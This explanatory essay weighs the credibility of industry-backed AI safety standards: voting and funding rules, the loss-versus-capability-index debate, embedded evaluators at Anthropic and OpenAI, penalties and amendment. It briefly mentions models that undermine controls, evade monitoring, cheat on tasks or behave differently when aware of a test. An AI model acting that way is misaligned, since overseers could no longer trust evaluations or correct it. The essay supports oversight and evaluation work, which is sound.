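The promise to pause in Anthropic's 2023 policy had never forced it to stop training a model, so removing the promise did not immediately change what the company did. The change would matter only if a new model became too dangerous for the available safeguards while a rival was close behind. Anthropic would have had to pause in that situation under the 2023 policy, but under the new one it could continue and publish a report on the risk.

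## What makes a developer-backed standard credible

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody else had control over the text. A standard with a dozen signatories has the same weakness if they alone write it, fund it and judge whether they have kept it. To check for this weakness, a reader can ask who may join and vote, who funds the standard, who chooses how to measure compliance, and who checks it and may publish the results. The reader can also ask what the consequences of a breach are, who can amend the text, and what happens to outsiders.

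### Votes and money

Voting rules can keep companies from setting their own limits if members from outside those companies can adopt a rule that all the companies oppose. Suppose a board of 12 needs a two-thirds majority, or eight votes. If developers hold four seats, the other eight members can outvote them, but with five seats developers can block any rule. Seats held by a company's subsidiaries and paid consultants should count as developer seats. The body also has to publish its members' employers so that people can check how many seats developers hold.

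Funding rules protect a standards body from a large member that threatens to withdraw its money after a decision it dislikes. A body funded entirely by industry can still be credible, as FINRA shows, provided that members cannot withhold their fees. If three founders each gave SAFA 30% of its budget one year at a time, any of them could force deep cuts by leaving. A binding promise to pay for five years, even after resigning, would remove much of that power. Part of the money should pay for outsiders' time, because a consumer group gets little from its vote if it cannot afford to have anyone read the drafts.

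### Who chooses the measure

A developer that picks the measure for a safety limit can pick one that leaves it room to grow. To be credible, a measure should track the danger and work the same way for every company, and someone other than the developer should run the test. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about a measure for a safety limit in November and December 2026.

On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The model gives a probability *p* to each fragment of text that actually comes next, and over *N* fragments:

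loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives two correct fragments probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has lower perplexity and loss.

OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits on how capable AI becomes, with safeguards required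 before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Loss has advantages over computing power as a measure of a model's capability. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both use computing power to decide which models to cover, but developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, and loss reflects those gains. In a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus called it "directionally much better than just compute" but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

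Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers and teaches it to solve problems and write code. The figures below, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

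| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores far higher. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model by this index.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the measured loss by arranging training or formatting the test differently. The third is that a cap on pretraining would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks may be more dangerous. These objections apply most strongly to a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki wanted other measurements too, so the two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest.

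A harder problem is that each developer would test its models on its own private code. If Google and OpenAI both reported a loss of 0.80, their models could still differ greatly, because one company's code may be easier to predict than the other's. Outsiders could compare how quickly each company's loss was falling, but not the losses themselves, and a common limit requires comparable losses. The Rupture Brief also notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks.

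The choice of measure can decide which developer has to stop. Suppose Developer A has a loss of 0.80 and a capability score of 150, while Developer B has a loss of 0.86 and a score of 158. A loss limit of 0.82 would stop only A, and a score limit of 155 would stop only B. Each could argue sincerely for the measure that lets it continue. A developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning would generally prefer a limit on loss.

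Anthropic's alternative has a similar weakness. Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. But its capability index draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. The index's results can also vary considerably depending on which models are included. When METR used it to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but 1.4 times with all developers' models included, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports.

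Neither proposal proves that the company behind it wanted an advantage. A safer arrangement would have an independent body keep a secret set of texts and tasks, run them on every developer's models and publish several scores. Developers would have to give that body both their finished models and the versions from immediately after pretraining.

### Who checks and what they may publish

Outside checks protect against a company breaking its promises in private. A scheme provides this protection if its evaluators do not depend on the company, can see what the company's staff see, and can publish unfavorable findings without the company's consent.

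Access during development matters because a model can do harm before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much too early for tests of a finished model to catch. Apollo is an evaluator and benefits from wider access, but the break-in did happen during a test, not after a launch.

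In September Altman joined Amodei in promising outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sizov (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* that the six METR researchers at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR researchers as they would with colleagues.

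OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work, which makes it the weakest public check of the four.

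The main terms come from the companies, from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ between assessors, so the right-hand column names the organisation where a term may not apply to all of them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Outside assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and records; Transluce does not consider its access "employee-like" |
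| Contact with staff | Encouraged | Apollo must involve OpenAI first if the employee lacks prior approval |
| Veto on publishing | None | No general veto, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Preset categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Delays | Unclear | OpenAI may request them |
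| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it finds them justified | Apollo and Transluce may explain how they affected the conclusions |
| Payment | None for METR's autumn assessment; free use of models | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs |

Anthropic's terms are better on almost every point. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because it covers the period in which Apollo thinks problems begin. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside the company's management will see them, but the public will not.

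Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitoring system had been off for a week and the records did not show it, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish this. Apollo could tell readers if OpenAI refused to confirm it.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators have at least begun to write a standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, and Transluce plans to document its working conditions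 under it.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators, or they may keep quiet about problems that the records do not show. A scheme could help by stating in writing what staff may tell evaluators and letting someone outside the company review any punishment for talking to them.

### What METR's work at Anthropic has achieved

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. In May METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

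Without the closer access METR then received, the public would have known only Anthropic's more reassuring account. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

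However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from that report, whereas the rule it announced in October limits redactions to much narrower preset categories. The assessment began in August, before that announcement, so later ones may follow the narrower rule.

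A committee of the British Parliament asked to see the missing information. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. In the letter, White accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic has a fair reason to keep training methods from its rivals, but that does not explain why a few security-cleared officials could not read the report in private.

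The public therefore has to trust METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

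METR's criticisms are good evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The concern about access remains, and it is harder to fix without a law. A company could sign a multi-year contract with a large financial penalty for ending access early.

Someone also has to decide who is qualified to evaluate. In October Singapore announced an accreditation programme for firms that test AI applications. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the first five firms had passed technical, operational and financial checks. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of testing a firm has shown it can do well. SAFA would set similar qualifications for people who audit its own founders, so it would need outsiders to decide who qualifies.

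### Tests that need no invitation

Evaluators can also work without an agreement with the developer. Transluce plans to continue its fully public research and incident investigations alongside its pilot at OpenAI. An outside group could, for example, buy ordinary access to every developer's models, give each model the same tasks and publish how often each one cheated.

Such a test would not depend on membership, so it could include xAI, which has no reported role in SAFA. It could also reveal differences between two models from the same developer, which a company-wide safety label would not show.

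Public tests have their own limits. They cover only models that outsiders can use, so they would miss a dangerous model still in development. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models can behave differently when they are aware of a test. The tester also chooses the tasks, which are a small sample of what agents do. Embedded evaluators can look for causes and hidden failures, but public testers don't need a company's permission to report results that embarrass it.

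### Breaches, amendments and outsiders

Penalties protect against companies that sign a standard for its good publicity. A penalty passes if breaking the rule costs more, on average, than it earns:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $100 million by skipping a test and launching a month early, and has a one-in-four chance of being caught. To deter this, the penalty must exceed $400 million. California's $1 million maximum is far too low, while the EU's maximum fine for a large developer would be enough if officials were willing to impose something close to it.

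A private body could create a penalty by contract. For example, SAFA's founders could each deposit $400 million with an independent trustee, and a panel of outsiders could take a company's deposit after a serious breach. The company could still resign, but it would not get its deposit back in time to avoid the penalty. A company's willingness to make the deposit would be a good sign of how seriously it took the standard. No report suggests that the founders are considering this.

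The rules for amending a standard have to prevent companies from weakening it when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its own policy, but they also have to allow updates before the standard becomes useless. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, shows how quickly a measure can become outdated. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. A safety standard that still relied on MMLU could hardly distinguish between today's best models.

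A standards body can manage both dangers by setting separate rules for changing the test questions and changing the accepted level of risk. Technical staff could replace worn-out questions at any time, but anyone who wanted to accept more risk would have to publish the reasons, wait for comments and win the votes of members from outside the companies. This separation would be imperfect, because replacing a hard test with an easy one also weakens a standard. The staff would therefore need to run the old and new tests side by side for a while and publish both sets of results.

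Rules for outsiders matter to competitors as well as to the public. A small developer should be able to get the same test as members at a fair price without joining, and to appeal to someone other than its rivals if it fails. A large developer should not be able to avoid the standard's burdens by not joining. The EU code does well on the second point because Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties as the signatories.

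### Four arrangements compared

The table applies the tests to SAFA as its founders planned it in September, the White House accord, the EU code and the Frontier Model Forum. "Unclear" means the public evidence discussed here does not settle the point.

| Test | SAFA as planned | White House accord | EU code | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins and votes | Undecided | Fail: executives and officials shaped it; outsiders have no vote | Pass: independent experts wrote it | Fail: members are developers; voting rules unclear |
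| Who pays | Probably industry; terms unclear | Unclear | Pass: a public office does the checking | Unclear |
| Who chooses the measure | SAFA; outsiders' role undecided | Fail: each company | Partly: the law decides who is covered, but companies decide how much risk to accept | Fail: each company |
| Who checks and may publish | Undecided | Partly: outside auditor, but reports go to the company's board | Partly: the AI Office can run tests; evaluators' right to publish is unclear | Fail: it does not certify models |
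| What a breach costs | Undecided | Fail: no penalty | Pass on paper: large fines under the Act | Fail: no penalty |
| Who can amend the text | Undecided | Unclear | Partly: the Commission consults signatories; outsiders' role unclear | Unclear |
| What happens to outsiders | Undecided; some might be covered later | Fail: staying out costs nothing | Pass: same legal duties | Fail: staying out costs nothing |

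The EU code does best largely because it is backed by law. Its weakest point is the measure of acceptable risk, which companies set for themselves. A company can therefore follow every procedure and still release a model that most people would consider too dangerous. Simply counting the criteria the code meets would hide this weakness.

The accord calls for an external auditor or evaluator but does not specify how much access they should get. OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting this commitment, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, although they fall short of what Altman promised in September. Anthropic's broader access for METR would also meet it.

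Most entries in SAFA's column are still undecided, so its founders could design a body that passes. They control the votes, funding and publication rules. They can set penalties for members by contract, but they can do little about a large developer that never joins.

### Which failures each side could accept

Supporters of developer-led standards could accept industry money and a large role for companies in the first drafts in return for expertise and speed, but they have less reason to accept weak checking. Amodei himself called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to slow down. A company that agrees to wait for its rivals needs to know that they are waiting too, so a standard without checks or penalties would not give its supporters what they most want.

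People who want each company to set its own safeguards could accept having no common measure, no voting members and no penalty beyond lawsuits and lost customers. They would object most to a standard that shut out newcomers or was slow to change. But Zuckerberg's argument relies on customers avoiding badly behaved models, which they can do only if someone tells them which models those are. People who share his view should therefore welcome public tests by outsiders, including when Meta's own models do poorly.

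Critics who want public authority behind the standard could accept company engineers on the committees and even an industry-funded body, as long as a regulator could overrule it. They would not accept a standard that a company could profit from breaching, or one that let a company keep an evaluator's evidence from Parliament. In return, they would probably have to accept slower amendments, which is a serious drawback if models change several times while officials are still reviewing one test.
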